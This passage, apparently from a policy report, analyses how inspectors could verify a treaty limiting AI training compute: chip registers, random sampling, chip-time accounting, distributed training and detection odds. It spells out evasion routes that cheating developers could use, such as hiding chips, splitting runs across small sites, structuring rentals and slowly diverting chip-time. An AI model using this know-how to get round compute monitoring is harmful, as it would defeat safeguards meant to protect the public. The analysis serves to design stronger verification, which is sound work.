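The register would be incomplete at the start, because chips that already exist could enter it only if their owners declared them. Inspectors would have to search for the rest. If the stock of chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, those made before the register began would be only 16% of it after two years. But there would still be tens of millions of them, and a cheat needs 80 to reach 10^24 FLOP in a year.

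A register also has to stay correct after the chips are installed, and owners can move them. American policymakers increasingly see location verification as one answer, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview about a study of the subject by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a key that only it holds. Light travels 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds, so if the reply comes back within that time, the chip can't be more than 1,500 km away, because the signal had to go both ways.

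The test could be accurate enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in Beijing. It would be less useful in a treaty whose parties may all own chips, because someone could move 800 chips from a declared data centre to a hidden one 50 km away and still pass. An unplugged chip can't reply, so the treaty would need to require owners to promptly explain any missing reply and let an inspector see the chip.

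### Checking a random sample

Inspectors can't examine every chip in a large data centre, but they don't have to. They can use the same approximate formula as for the cans of plutonium:

n = N(1 − β^(1/r)).

Here N is the number of chips on the list, r is the number that are missing or fake, β is the chance the inspectors will accept of finding none of those r chips, and n is the number of randomly chosen chips they have to check. With 100,000 declared chips, 800 missing or fake, and a 5% chance of finding none of them, β^(1/r) is 0.05^(1/800), or 0.99626, and n is about 374. The table gives other cases for the same site.

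| Chips missing | What they could train in a year | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 10^26 FLOP | 38 |
| 800 | 10^25 FLOP | 374 |
| 80 | 10^24 FLOP | about 3,700 |
| 8 | 10^23 FLOP | about 31,000 |

When only a small share of the chips is missing, the number of checks needed, n, is close to 3N/r, where N is the total number of chips and r is the number missing. Cutting the limit on training compute tenfold therefore requires about ten times as many checks, as does a site ten times as large with the same number of chips missing. In a worldwide register of 20 million chips, inspectors would need about 75,000 checks to detect 800 missing chips and 735,000 to detect 80.

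Spreading the loss over many sites does not help the thief if inspectors sample at random from the whole list of chips. Suppose the 100,000 chips are in 100 halls with 1,000 each. Whether all 800 missing chips come from one hall or eight come from every hall, 374 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But the inspectors have to be ready to visit any hall. If they save on travel by choosing ten halls at random and checking every chip there, they are certain to detect the loss if eight chips are missing from every hall, but have only a 10% chance of detecting it if all 800 are missing from one hall.

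The formula assumes that the inspector can recognise a fake. If each check detects a fake only half the time, the number of checks needed doubles, to about 750 for 800 missing chips. If inspectors only read labels, a good copy will pass every check. In *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Allen quotes a December 2024 investigation by The Information into how smugglers did this. When they heard of an upcoming inspection, they copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other servers. In the Super Micro case, too, prosecutors allege that the group used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector.

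Inspectors can make it harder to swap a chip for a decoy by arriving without notice and by running a test calculation, which would expose an empty case. If the chip holds a secret key, inspectors can have it sign a random number, which a decoy with a copied label could not do. Searching the register for duplicate serial numbers is less useful, because the real chip is in a hidden building and has no entry of its own in the register.

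Inspections will also turn up honest mistakes in the records. If 100 of the 100,000 entries are wrong, a sample of 374 has a 31% chance of including at least one. In a reprocessing plant, inspectors may never learn whether a small discrepancy was an error or a theft. With chips, they can usually find the misplaced chip or the missing form, so the treaty can let them follow up every discrepancy without accusing anyone.

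### Accounting for chip-time

Now suppose that the sample turns up nothing and all 100,000 chips, which are H100s, are in their racks. In a year they have 876 million chip-hours available. The owner declares 720 million hours of work, 100 million idle hours and 47 million lost to faults, which leaves 9 million unexplained, or about 1%. One percent of the cluster's year is 1,000 chip-years:

1,000 × 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP = 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP.

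An owner who can account for 99% of a cluster's chip-time over a year could still have trained a model above a limit of 10^25 FLOP. To rule out a training run above 10^24 FLOP, the unexplained share would have to stay below 0.08%, or about seven hours of the whole cluster running. Dean and Larsen's suggested audit error of about 6% is far larger than either the 1% or the 0.08%.

A perfect balance proves little by itself, because the owner supplies the entries. The owner can hide the 9 million hours by reporting 109 million idle hours instead of 100 million, or by overstating how much time a declared job needed. Unlike a missing chip, a false entry leaves no empty slot for an inspector to find. Inspectors therefore have to check each category against evidence that the owner does not fully control, such as power use and network traffic.

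Cloud companies' billing records already provide part of the data. Ansari classifies them as usable now because they show how many chip-hours each customer used, on what kind of chip and with what network connections. In one proposal that Ansari describes, providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total approached a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. But each provider sees only its own customers' usage, so a customer could avoid a warning by splitting the work among several providers. Billing records also don't cover companies or governments that run their own chips.

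Meters inside the chips would cover these cases. The H100 already counts the operations it performs, but Ansari judges these counters the weakest basis for metering against a dishonest owner, because they are meant for finding faults and the owner can reach them through the chip's firmware. Purpose-built meters could be small. In one design, 10,000 separate security blocks would together take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors. Nobody has yet built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips.

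The public knows much less about chip-time than about chips. Lists of chip owners don't show who trains models, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from other companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the leading developers use. Its estimate for Google DeepMind in December 2025 is about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The chips that make up the difference between those two figures could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in under five hours. Even an exact figure for a developer's capacity would not show what the developer used it for.

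### Why a treaty needs both

The table compares the two kinds of diversion.

| | Diverting chips | Diverting chip-time |
|---|---|---|
| How a cheat does it | Keeps chips off the register, reports them as scrap or leaves fakes in their place | Runs a hidden job and reports the time as declared work, idle time or faults |
| What the cheat gains | About one chip-year per H100 every year | Only the time diverted so far |
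| What inspectors can find later | A missing or fake chip | Records from the time, and perhaps the model |
| What would reverse it | Recovering the chips, and any model trained on them | Deleting every copy of the model |

A diverted chip keeps working until someone finds it, so the number of chips that matters depends on how long they could stay hidden. If inspectors check the stock thoroughly once a year, 800 missing H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP before the next check. If chips could stay hidden for five years, 160 would be enough. If inspectors sampled the stock every three months, it would take 3,200. More frequent sampling therefore lets inspectors use a larger r, the number of missing chips each sample is designed to detect. Four visits a year take about 94 checks each, or 376 in total, which is almost the same work as one annual sample of 374 but detects diversion earlier.

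Diverted chip-time is harder to undo than a diversion of chips, although it does not keep producing computation as diverted chips do. Inspectors who recover 800 chips after three months can put them back in the register and know that no further training will happen on them. They can't recover chip-time that has already been used. They would have to find the weights it produced, and a search can't prove that no other copy exists. Diverted chips also lead to a loss of chip-time as soon as someone uses them, so it is best to find them before they are running.

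Neither set of records can replace the other. A perfect register would show where every chip is, but the cluster with 9 million unexplained hours would still pass every check of its stock. Perfect usage records from declared clusters would not reveal the 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's sites. The flow equation also takes its first term, available chip-time, from the stock equation. If a declared data centre has 100,800 chips but the register lists 100,000, the available chip-time calculated for a year is 800 chip-years too low. The owner can use the extra 800 chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP, and the accounts for the other 100,000 will balance exactly.

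Usage records can sometimes reveal such an error. The extra 800 chips would need about 0.8% more power than the declared ones, which is too little to notice on the building's meter but might be obvious on the circuit that supplies their racks. If network logs record 100,800 chips exchanging data, the inspectors know that the register is wrong without first finding the extra chips.

The treaty could do without most of the flow accounting only if the chips were switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten propose this for hardware whose use inspectors can't verify. After counting the chips and sealing the power supply, an inspector only has to confirm that the seal is intact. That would take far less effort than checking 876 million chip-hours, but the owner would lose all the lawful work the chips could have done.

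## Splitting a training run across many small clusters

A cluster threshold does not cover chips in sets below the threshold, such as the sets of up to 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. Their draft forbids owners to combine these sets but relies partly on slow connections to prevent it. Newer training methods need far less communication, and startups have used them to train models with tens of billions of weights over the internet.

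### Why large runs used to need one site

In data parallelism, the usual way of dividing up training, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different data. After every step, the groups exchange the weight changes they have computed and apply the average, so all the copies stay identical.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long the communication would take over a home connection that uploads 60 million bits per second (Mbit/s). DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, and sending and receiving one set of changes to them, at 32 bits per weight, would take about eight days. The model needed about 235,000 training steps, so the communication alone would take about 5,000 years.

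Distance also adds delays. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil explained that data takes time to load and unload at every connection along the way, and that light in optical fibre travels at only two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. He considered it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers.

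### Training with less communication

In 2023 researchers published a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", that makes the exchanges much rarer. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and trains on its own data for H steps without contacting the others.
2. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones and sends off the difference.
3. The sites' differences are averaged, the average updates the shared model, and the next round begins.

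If θ stands for the shared weights, θₘ for the weights at site m after its H steps, and M for the number of sites, the simplest form of the update is

new θ = θ − α × (1/M) × Σ(θ − θₘ).

With α = 1, this just averages the sites' weights. DiLoCo also carries part of each update into the next one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that this produces a much better final model than plain averaging.

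The sites now communicate once every H steps, so the traffic falls by a factor of H. Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo lost only a little performance with H as high as 500, which would reduce the 5,000 years to ten.

Compression further reduces the amount of data sent. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each site sent only the 64 most important numbers out of every 4,096. Each number took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to mark its position, so a block needed 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Each site kept a record of what it had left out and added it to later updates. The sites exchanged data every 30 steps. With those settings, the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example would shrink to about 14 months. A variant called Streaming DiLoCo also lets the chips continue training while data is being sent.

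*Decoupled DiLoCo* also lets the sites train without staying synchronised. A coordinator waits for a minimum number of sites, merges their work and moves on, and a site that has dropped out catches up later. Google DeepMind (2026) used this method to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 billion bits per second (Gbit/s), which existing links between data centres can provide. The company wanted to protect its training from hardware failures, but the same feature means that inspectors may not be able to stop a run by closing one site.

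### The largest runs so far

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two uses of these methods. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates chips in several places. In decentralised training, many contributors pool their chips without a central coordinator. A government or company that wanted to break a treaty would probably choose distributed training, but most of the public evidence on training over the internet comes from startups that favour decentralised training.

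| Model | Weights | Tokens | Training compute | Chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 5 |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | about 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 23 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 38 |

The first two models were weak for their size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Lidin and colleagues measured 24% for Consilience, about what guessing would give, and 33% for INTELLECT-1. Covenant-72B scored 67%, slightly more than Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained in the ordinary way on nearly twice as much text, but it did slightly worse on some other tests. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and *ImportAI 449* (2026) says people would have enjoyed Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but that it looks old-fashioned now. About 20 participants trained it, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips.

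These runs are small by industry standards. Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. But it doubts that decentralised runs will catch up this decade, because the projects can't gather enough chips.

Training runs split across small clusters would reach a low limit sooner. Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, used almost half of the 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues would allow. If the compute used by projects of this kind grows 20-fold a year, they would reach 10^24 FLOP three months after that release and 10^25 FLOP about nine months later.

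Reinforcement learning is easier to split up than pretraining, because most of the work is running the model to produce attempts at a task, which the sites can do with a slightly outdated copy. In one such run, INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines produced attempts. The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models may therefore be easier to evade this way than the main limit.

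### How much efficiency is lost

Copies of a model that train separately diverge, and averaging them produces a worse model than training a single copy with the same number of operations. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes this as the tradeoff for DiLoCo's reduced communication. Epoch AI interprets the published experiments as showing that going from one site to eight is equivalent to reducing compute by a factor of 1.5.

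Suppose that every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5. The penalty for N sites is then

1.5^(log₈ N) ≈ N^0.195,

which gives about 2.1 for 50 sites, 2.5 for 100 and 6 for 10,000. The last figure matches Epoch AI's own extrapolation, which it calls naive. A developer could make up for a sixfold loss by using six times as many chips or training for six times as long, but both leave more for inspectors to find.

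### MIRI's estimate of what a hidden network could do

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a study for MIRI, examines whether a developer could use these methods to get round the proposal by Scher and colleagues. The imagined developer has plenty of money, keeps every site within the limit of 16 H100s, and connects the sites at only 100 Mbit/s. A regulator is actively searching for the network. Rahman's simulator first estimates how much ordinary, single-site training the network's work is worth:

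effective compute = operations performed × η.

η is the fraction left after the losses from splitting, the product of several smaller fractions. Infrequent exchanges reduce it by about 2 to 10% in the runs modelled, and compression by about 1%. The largest loss usually comes from averaging many copies of the model that have learned from different data, which can leave between 15% and 90%. If the model is too large for one site, the developer has to spread its layers over several, which causes a further loss.

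The simulator's second correction is for model size. A small site can hold only a small model, so a large network of these sites trains a small model on far more text than is efficient. The last column of the table shows how much compute a well-planned training run at a single site would need to produce a model of the same quality.

| Target | Sites | Cost of hardware | η | Equivalent well-planned training |
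|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 80% | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 37% | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) | 101 | $91 million | 26% | 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25) | 625 | $441 million | 15% | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 39% | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

All these runs last 740 days. Rahman takes this as the practical maximum because a longer run would produce a worse model than one that started later with better chips, better methods and more money. The formula for the maximum is 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I), where the terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At current rates, it gives about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that the treaty would slow growth in all three, which raises the maximum to about two years.

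Two sites with 32 H100s between them can exceed the limit of 10^24 FLOP if they use 8-bit arithmetic. With 16-bit arithmetic, they would reach only about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP in that time. The developer would then need three or four sites, and the additional sites would hardly help the inspectors.

Larger networks gain much less than their size suggests. Going from 34 sites to 101 triples the cost of the hardware, but the resulting model is equivalent to only about 20% more well-planned training. The table does not fully support Rahman's conclusions that distributed training can pass every existing or proposed threshold and that it can match current frontier models. It stops at 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of the thresholds for the bans proposed by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues, and its most expensive model is equivalent to about 1/24 of Grok 4's compute. Rahman considers the second correction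 too harsh where a model gets only moderately more text than is efficient, since developers often do this on purpose to make the model cheaper to run, but at 10^26 FLOP the model gets 51 times the efficient amount.

The figures for large networks are also extrapolations. The experiments behind the main loss factors used models of up to 16 billion weights and no more than 16 copies, and Rahman extends them to up to 250 times more copies. One pessimistic assumption about spreading a model over several sites would halve the result for 2,000 sites. But Covenant-72B did better than the simulator had assumed, compressing its data about nine times more than the original setting with little loss of quality.

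Rahman adds that even a six-month run would pass the relevant thresholds by a wide margin, but this can't be true of the cheapest networks in the table. A quarter of the time gives a quarter of the compute, so the two sites would reach only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer trying to cheat within six months would need at least four times as many sites.

### A limit on memory

Scher and colleagues' definition of a cluster originally counted only the chips' computing speed, but some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty of Nvidia's A100 chips are about as fast as 16 H100s, but have 4,000 GB of memory instead of 1,280 GB. Memory is valuable to a split network because each site normally has to hold the whole model, plus the working data for training. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B*, a developer's account of its own run with a hundred billion weights, says that the smallest participant's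 memory limits how large a model most such projects can train.

MIRI has therefore added a memory limit, so a set of chips now has to be registered if it exceeds 16 H100s in either computing capacity or memory (1,280 GB). According to Rahman, this reduces the largest model that fits in an unregistered site from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. The developer then has to accept a worse model or spread a larger one over several sites, which is less efficient.

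In an April blog post, MIRI estimated that the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many sites. Rahman's full study in May kept the fivefold figure but put the extra cost at roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The cost rises less than the number of sites because each site is smaller. A site could have had 50 A100s under the old rule but can have only 16 under the new one, so five times as many sites need 1.6 times as many chips.

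The change does not affect the two-site network in the first row of Rahman's table or the 10^26 FLOP network. Both use sets of 16 H100s, which have exactly 1,280 GB of memory and so remain legal. To make a run of 10^24 FLOP harder, the drafters would have to lower the limit of 16, and the rules would then cover more of the small companies and laboratories that they wanted to leave alone. The memory limit places little burden on such users, because a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 GB.

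### How small a site can inspectors find?

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that inspectors can find most sites with 10,000 H100s, largely because of their cooling equipment. A site of that size produces about 10 megawatts of heat but fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. In the United States, cooling towers are common on very large commercial buildings, but only 3% of smaller ones have them. An array of towers beside a modest building therefore stands out in a satellite image.

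| Site | Power | Cooling equipment | Can outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Mostly |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those of hospitals and hotels | Poorly |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive exterior |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four is a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their 10,000-chip figure depends on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better, but if owners hide their sites, nobody can rule out the existence of even those with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

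Electricity records add some information because data centres draw almost the same power day and night, but so do refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines. At about 1 kilowatt per chip, a site with 16 H100s draws about 16 kilowatts, and millions of US businesses draw more.

A cheat who wants 10^25 FLOP in a year needs 800 H100s at full efficiency. These would be hard to see from above even in one building, so splitting them up adds little protection against satellites. It helps against inspectors who get inside, because an unregistered room with 800 H100s breaks the treaty, while one with 16 is legal.

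### More sites give more chances of discovery

Fifty sites with 16 H100s each supply 800 chip-years in a year, enough for 10^25 FLOP if splitting costs nothing. Suppose that each site has a 2% chance of discovery during the year, independently of the others. The chance that inspectors find at least one is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%.

If splitting halves the efficiency, the cheat needs 100 sites, and the chance that at least one is detected rises to 87%. Epoch AI's trend implies a somewhat larger penalty, which means about 130 sites and a 93% chance. The 2% chance of detecting each site is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real figure.

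Spreading the run over a longer time doesn't help the cheat much either. If the 2% applies to each site in each year, the risk depends on the total number of site-years. Fifty sites running for two years make 100 site-years, which again gives inspectors an 87% chance of finding at least one site. A slower run does need fewer sites, so it loses less efficiency. By Epoch AI's trend, about 55 sites could finish in two years, with an 89% chance of discovery instead of 93%.

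The next table applies the same 2% a year to Rahman's two-year networks. The last column shows the per-site detection probability inspectors would need for a 90% chance of finding at least one site.

| Network | Site-years | Chance of finding at least one site | Yearly chance per site needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, 2 sites | 4 | 8% | 44% |
| 10^25 FLOP, 34 sites | 68 | 75% | 3.3% |
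| 10^25 FLOP, five times as many sites | 340 | 99.9% | 0.7% |
| 10^26 FLOP, 4,706 sites | 9,412 | almost 100% | 0.02% |

The third row shows why the memory limit may be worth having even though it raises the cost by only about half. The first row is difficult because a strict limit on training compute covers smaller runs, which need fewer sites and so give inspectors fewer chances to detect them.

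All these percentages hold only if the discoveries are independent, which they may not be. If inspectors can find the network only through an informer in the organisation that runs it, and there is a 2% chance that one comes forward, the chance of discovery is 2% whether there are two sites or a hundred. A shared supplier could instead raise the chance of discovery, because one set of delivery records might reveal every address at once.

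### Why one find may prove nothing

Finding a site is only the beginning, because its owner can still deny that it belongs to a network.

The number of lawful sites makes this worse. Suppose there are 10,000 lawful sites of this size and a hidden network of 100. Inspectors have a test that flags half of the network's sites but also 1% of the lawful ones. If they could check every site, they would flag 50 of the network's sites and 100 lawful ones, so two out of three flagged sites would be lawful.

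The model stored in the chips' memory could be better evidence. In the usual form of DiLoCo, every site holds a complete copy of the model, so inspectors with access to the memory could test what it can do. Sixteen H100s would need about 50 years to perform 10^25 FLOP. If the model performs like one that took that much compute, and it isn't a published model or a modified version of one, the owner would have to explain how it was trained. Inspectors would need the right to examine weights at sites too small to have to register, which many owners would resist.

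The copies also make a discovery harder to act on. Seizing one site leaves the model intact at all the others, and with asynchronous training the run can continue without the seized site. An early raid would also warn the rest of the network. Rahman therefore recommends that inspectors coordinate visits to all suspected sites instead of inspecting them one by one.

### Compute structuring and the case against thresholds

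Dean Ball, a policy writer, saw this as an argument against compute thresholds in general. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written after the veto of California's SB 1047, Ball discusses rules that would require data centres to check the identity of customers who rent enough computing power to train a large model. Anyone who wants to avoid such a rule can work out from its threshold how small each piece of a training run has to be. Almost everyone in AI also has a reason to improve split training, including large companies short of electricity and Chinese developers short of chips. Ball warns that governments that try to control AI this way may drive much of its development underground, as the war on drugs did with drugs.

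Kryś and colleagues call this evasion "compute structuring". In banking, structuring means dividing a large sum into several transactions that are each too small to report. Suppose cloud companies have to report any customer who uses more than 100 chip-years. A developer who needs 800 could rent 90 from each of nine companies, and none of them would have to report the developer. Low-communication training makes this practical because it lets the nine clusters train the same model at the same time.

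As in banking, the remedy is for somebody to add up the accounts, so cloud companies would have to share information about their customers with one another or with a regulator. Kryś and colleagues think that the volume of data a customer's chips exchange and the addresses they communicate with might also reveal structuring, but companies would need to pool this information too. They found that work on customer checks and on monitoring what chips do was progressing too slowly.

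The best-known reply to worries like Ball's comes from Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, in Transformer's article. They point out that only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a frontier model, even if they split the training across several sites. Governments can track these companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies know who is renting large amounts of compute. Splitting a training run changes how developers can use chips, but it doesn't reduce the number they need, a point Kryś and colleagues also stress.

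Part of this reply is out of date. Heim and Pilz expected that small data centres would need new fibre-optic cables between them, whose construction would be easy to notice. Google DeepMind has since trained across regions at speeds that existing links can provide, and Covenant-72B was trained over the ordinary internet. Ball had wondered whether split training would work at all across facilities with different owners. Covenant-72B's training showed that it can, at least for a model of that size.

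The argument about chips and money still holds for the largest runs. Rahman's network for 10^26 FLOP needs about 75,000 chips and $3.8 billion of hardware, which workers have to buy, install and repair at 4,706 addresses. Each extra worker might report it. A network for 10^25 FLOP leaves much less evidence, since it has only 544 chips, about a thousandth of the number that Epoch AI thinks smugglers have taken into China. Rahman's table has only 34 sites at this level, or about 170 with the memory limit. MIRI's blog post says that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites, and that its operators could never be sure all the technicians would stay silent.

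Which countermeasures work, and whether splitting a run is worth the cost, also depend on who is cheating. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against companies and other private groups but of little use against states, which other countries' programmes can't easily reach. A chip registry with location checks, the memory limit and short-notice inspections all get a "medium" rating against states. A private developer under today's laws would have little reason to split a run to avoid some paperwork, because Rahman estimates that splitting triples the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP. A government that has signed a ban but still wants the model might readily pay $31 million.

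## Taking chip-time slowly from declared clusters

Taking chip-time slowly from a declared cluster is the closest equivalent in computing to the protracted diversion of plutonium. The cluster's owner can train a prohibited model without hidden buildings, unregistered chips or a network of small sites. If the owner diverts 1% of the time of 100,000 H100s to an undeclared job, the job gets 1,000 chip-years a year and reaches 10^25 FLOP in just under ten months. Every chip is still on the register and in its rack, and 99% of the work is what the owner declared.

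The owner could set aside 1,000 chips and report them as busy with something else, or give the whole cluster to the hidden job for about 14 minutes a day. The owner could also run the job in the background on every chip, using capacity the declared work leaves spare. The background job is probably the hardest to catch, for much the same reason that an almost even theft was hardest to catch in the Karlsruhe model plant.

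### What blurs the books

Ideally, inspectors would compare the operations the chips performed with the operations the owner declared. But there is no simple way to measure the first number. Baker and colleagues note that a chip can run at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of its peak rate, depending on the task, the hardware and the software. One option is to estimate how much chip-time the declared work should have needed:

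chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation).

If the inspectors assume 40% utilisation and the owner's engineers secretly reach 40.4%, the declared work finishes in 99% of the expected time, leaving 1% for the hidden job. The inspectors could guard against this by assuming 45%, but an honest owner who achieves 40% could then explain only 89% of its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest giving owners technical help to reach the assumed rate. This would narrow the gap between the assumed and achieved rates, but is unlikely to bring it down to 1%.

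Faults make the accounts even less precise, because every step of a large training run waits for the slowest chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites reports of overheating chips and congested links that cut throughput by tens of percent, for tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes alone shift throughput by 1–2% over a day. A steady loss of 1% would be hard to notice among these variations.

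Chips also repeat some work during training. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight and token. Two are for the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and four are for the backward pass, which works out how to change the weights. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculate them later, which can add two more operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a cheat could exploit the difference. An owner could declare this recalculation but keep the results in memory instead, freeing up to a quarter of the operations. Baker and colleagues would cap the ratio of operations performed to operations needed. This is easy for inference, where the two are normally equal, but a strict cap would make training considerably less efficient.

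The owner only needs to show that too little unverified chip-time remains for a violation, so the accounts don't have to match exactly. By one rough estimate, verification would substantially slow hidden training only if it accounted for more than 95% of the computation. But 5% of this cluster's computation over a year would still be six times what a 10^25 FLOP run needs.

### Re-running a random sample

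Inspectors can avoid much of this trouble by checking what the chips were doing at random moments. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes how this could work for AI training. At random times, on average once every ten days, firmware on each chip would copy the part of the model in the chip's memory. The owner would keep the copy, and the inspectors would get a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the copy changes.

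The owner also keeps a transcript of each training run, with its code, settings, data and intermediate versions of the model. When inspectors select a chip, the owner has to produce a transcript that leads to the fingerprinted weights. The inspectors then re-run parts of it to check this, since repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original training.

For an owner with 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates that inspecting 771 chips a year gives a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. Spreading the hidden job thinly across the chips doesn't help. The 100,000 chips would make about 10,000 copies a day, and if the hidden job takes 1% of each chip's time, about 100 of those copies would contain pieces of the hidden model.

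The scheme needs firmware that the owner can't alter. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that no such firmware existed as of November 2026. Shavit also expected that some chips would have to be exempt at first, because firmware can't easily distinguish training from work such as climate modelling.

### Why going slowly does not beat sampling

The same idea works for slices of time. Call one hour on one eight-chip server a slot. The cluster has 12,500 servers, so it produces 300,000 slots a day. If inspectors check a random fraction s of all slots and always recognise a bad one, and the diverter uses D slots in total, then

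detection probability = 1 − (1 − s)^D.

The formula includes the number of diverted slots but not the time taken to divert them. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs 800 chip-years, or about 877,000 slots. Inspectors who check one slot a day have a 95% chance of checking at least one diverted slot, however slowly the owner diverts them.

The table compares this with balancing the books, where the error has a standard deviation of 1% of the cluster's chip-time. The error is systematic, so it doesn't average out. The false alarm rate is 5%.

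| Share diverted | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Chance that the balance detects it | Chance that one random check a day detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10 weeks | 99% | 95% |
| 1% | 10 months | 26% | 95% |
| 0.25% | 3.2 years | 8% | 95% |

Taking chip-time slowly makes diversion harder to detect in the balance, because the smaller share taken in each period is lost in the error. It makes little difference to sampling, because there are fewer bad slots each day but more days on which to find one. Shavit reached the same result for sampled chips, where stretching a run to as much as 100 times its original length cut the chance of detection by less than 5%.

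Sampling also gives earlier warning than a balance that inspectors test only at the end. With one check a day, a diverter who takes 1% of the chip-time has about an even chance of being caught within ten weeks.

The owner must commit to its record of each slot, for instance by handing over a hash, before it learns which slots the inspectors will choose. The inspectors must also draw from all slots, including those the owner reports as idle. In the earlier example of a year's chip-time accounts, the owner reported 147 million of 876 million chip-hours as idle or lost to faults. An idle hour has no computation to re-run, so inspectors need other evidence, such as a power reading, that the chips were idle.

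### When a slot is ambiguous

The formula also assumes that inspectors always recognise a bad slot. If the hidden job runs in the background on every chip and uses 1% of each slot, re-running the declared work gives the right answer every time. The only clue is that the work took 1% longer than necessary, so the inspectors again have to argue about utilisation.

Even honest work doesn't always reproduce exactly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to the same model produced 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the most likely next token. Computers round the result of each addition, so the total depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can vary with what else the server is processing.

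Karvonen and colleagues solve this by having the owner and the inspector use the same random seed, the number that determines the model's otherwise random choices. More than 98% of tokens then match. With 300 tokens, their test almost perfectly distinguishes a full model from a version with its weights compressed to 4 bits. A compressed model can need less chip-time, so an owner could declare the full model, serve customers with the compressed one and keep the chip-time saved. The test becomes less sensitive when it must allow for several types of chip, since results from honest owners then vary more. Baker and colleagues think exact reproduction is feasible if owners fix the seeds, keep the same requests together and do the arithmetic in whole numbers.

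But even an exact match shows only that the answer is right. The owner may still have exaggerated the work behind it. Baker and colleagues list three ways to do this:

- claiming to have run the same job more often than it did, which inspectors can counter by looking for near-duplicates;
- declaring an inference job whose answers the owner can predict more cheaply, which they can counter by asking for intermediate results as well;
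- submitting code with extra calculations that the chips never actually ran, which is the hardest of the three to rule out.

Unreliable checks can greatly increase the number of checks inspectors need. Suppose a check recognises only one bad slot in ten and wrongly flags 1% of honest slots. If the owner diverts 1% of the slots, the share flagged rises from 1% to 1.09%. If inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm overall, they would need about 130,000 checks for a 95% chance of detecting that rise, compared with 300 when every check is reliable. If their estimate of the share of honest slots wrongly flagged is off by 0.1 percentage points, more checks won't settle the question, because that error is larger than the 0.09-point rise and more checks don't reduce it.

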